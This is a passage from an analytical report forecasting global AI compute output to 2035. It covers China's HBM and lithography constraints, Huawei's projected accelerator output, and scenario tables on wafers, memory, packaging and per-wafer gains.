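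Accelerators made in older fabs would also need HBM, and they would do less with each gigabyte than newer ones. Older fabs could therefore help only when logic is scarcer than memory. In that case, a 7 nm accelerator could be worth making for small models or for work that can wait. Chip designers could also move supporting chips to 7 nm, which would free leading-edge wafers for accelerators.

### How much China could add

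Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they add up to 0.88 million H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Even that output depends on memory that Huawei can't easily replace. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators for 2026, only about 240,000 use HBM made in China, and half use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM.

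China's HBM production is growing fast from a small base. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, it would still make only about 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. By then, Huawei's weaker chips would explain almost as much of the gap as its lack of memory. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, and would get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times.

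In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China makes 2 million DRAM wafers per month and turns 30% of them into HBM. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100e that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. On Epoch AI's figures, that is true only of accelerators with Chinese-made HBM. The claim supports the council's case for keeping US export controls.

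Lithography will hold China back for longer than memory will. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, and that SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker are due to receive the first ones in 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s.

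That forecast may still be right. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the next stage as limited commercial deployment. The target is five machines a year, while ASML makes about 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Patel guessed that China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, though he called this "a shot in the dark". Reaching that level from five would require production to double every year.

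China also has a prototype EUV machine, but James reports that it had not made any chips by August 2026. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, though not in large numbers. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. If China has a working machine by 2028 and takes as long as ASML did, its fabs will start using EUV in volume between 2033 and 2035. Chinese EUV could therefore matter a great deal in the late 2030s, but it will probably add little to world output before 2035.

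### Where the recent growth came from

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. Annual output grows at about the same rate as the total when growth has been steady for a few years. New capacity grew 2.7× in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Leading-edge wafer production probably grew by about 20% over the year. The rest of the growth must have come from AI's rising share of wafers and from more computing per wafer, but nobody has measured either directly:

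| Growth in computing per wafer | Growth in AI's share | AI's share in 2026, if it was 12% in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.8× | 22% |
| 1.35× | 1.6× | 19% |
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 17% |

In every row, AI's rising share contributed more than new fabs did. In the first two, it also contributed more than better chips.

The true gain per wafer may have been near the low end that year. Most of Blackwell's 2.5-fold gain over the H100 came from a second large die, so computing per die rose by only a quarter. Rubin also has two large dies but does almost nine times as much computing as an H100. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet reported any Rubin sales for the quarter that ended in July 2026, so better chips should contribute more to growth in 2027.

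From the H100 to Rubin, computing per die rose about 4.4-fold in four years, or 1.45× a year. The gain per wafer was probably a little smaller, because Rubin moves some functions to extra chips that also take up wafer area. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1.4× a year. These rates include one very good generation and one modest one, so 1.2× to 1.5× a year seems a reasonable working assumption for the early 2030s.

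### Three cases for 2031 to 2035

A teaching tool from Stanford uses the rule that total AI computing grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. The rule is exact only if every input is equally scarce at the start. Otherwise, the slowest-growing input can lag for a while before it limits the total. The cases below assume that logic, HBM and packaging are in balance in 2030.

All the rates are yearly averages. The wafer figures come from the projection of installed EUV machines, with shipments after 2030 staying flat, growing 10% a year or growing 30%. The HBM figures are the low, middle and high rates from the earlier estimate of memory supply. The rates for packaging and for AI's share are judgments.

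| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| AI's share of them | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| **Most that logic allows** | 12% | 18% | 28% |
| HBM output | 11% | 26% | 47% |
| **Most that HBM allows**, with 8% more HBM per logic wafer | 3% | 17% | 36% |
| **Most that packaging allows** | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Slowest input | HBM | HBM | Logic |

The slowest-growing input limits how many wafers' worth of accelerators the industry can make. Multiplying that input's growth by the gain in computing per wafer gives the growth in computing output. The next table uses a gain of 1.35× a year for the yearly figures and the full range of 1.2× to 1.5× for the last column.

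| Output (2030 = 1) | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | Range for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.9–8.7 |
| Middle | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 5.4–16 |
| High | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 15 | 8.6–26 |

By comparison, compounding at 2.5× a year would give 98 in 2035.

Output was about 13 million H100e in 2025, so growth of 2.6× would bring it to 34 million in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow 2.1× a year, from 23 million in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, on a slightly different measure of computing. If the whole industry grows that fast until 2028 and then 1.7× a year, it will make about 400 million H100e in 2030 and nearly 4 billion in 2035 in the middle case. Huawei's output, optimistically 12–18 million, would be 3–5% of the 2030 total.

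The low case is pessimistic about HBM supply. If memory were that scarce, designers would probably stop adding more of it to each accelerator. Output could then grow about 1.5× a year instead of 1.4×, although the chips would run large models less well. The high case is optimistic, because it requires ASML, the memory makers and the packaging firms to all expand quickly for five years without a serious slump.

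### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case, where output in 2035 is 9.7 times its 2030 level.

| Assumption | Less favorable | Output in 2035 | More favorable | Output in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per wafer | 1.2× a year | 5.4 | 1.5× a year | 16 |
| HBM output | 11% a year | 5.1 | 47% a year | 10 |
| Extra HBM per logic wafer | 16% a year | 6.8 | None | 10 |
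| Packaging | 10% a year | 7.2 | 30% a year | 9.7 |
| AI's share of logic | No growth | 9.0 | 5% a year | 9.7 |
| Leading-edge wafers | 12% a year | 9.2 | 22% a year | 9.7 |

Growth in computing per wafer matters most overall. Growth of 1.5× a year instead of 1.2× triples output after five years, about as much as moving every physical input from its low case to its high case. This assumption also has the least evidence behind it for the 2030s, since Nvidia's published plans stop well before 2035.

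A large shortfall in HBM would hurt growth about as much as slow progress in chip design. Extra HBM would help very little, because logic would become the limit almost immediately. Building more fabs would also help very little on its own. In the middle case, raising wafer growth from 15% to 22% a year adds nothing unless memory makers also expand faster. Chipmakers and memory makers each have reason to expand cautiously if they doubt that the others will keep up.

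The last table gives average yearly growth from 2031 to 2035 for each combination:

| | Computing per wafer grows 1.2× | 1.35× | 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.23× | 1.39× | 1.54× |
| Middle | 1.40× | 1.58× | 1.75× |
| High | 1.54× | 1.73× | 1.92× |

None of these counts as compounding, which would need growth to stay near 2.5× a year. Most count as tapering, because growth would slow gradually from 2.6× in 2026 to about 2.1× by 2028, 1.7× by 2030 and 1.6× in the early 2030s. If HBM and packaging stopped limiting output sooner, AI would also finish taking capacity from other products sooner, and growth would fall from about 2.5× to 1.7× in a single year. That would be an abrupt slowdown, though output would still double every 16 months.

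Only the low case combined with slow progress in chips clearly counts as flattening, with growth of 1.23× a year. Two more combinations would count if 1.4× a year is considered low. Both the low case and slow progress in chips are more likely if AI spending disappoints.

For output to keep growing 2.5× a year, computing per wafer would have to improve about 1.95× a year in the high case and 2.1× in the middle case, or 28-fold and 45-fold over five years. The larger figure is close to the 50-fold improvement that Epoch AI considers possible.
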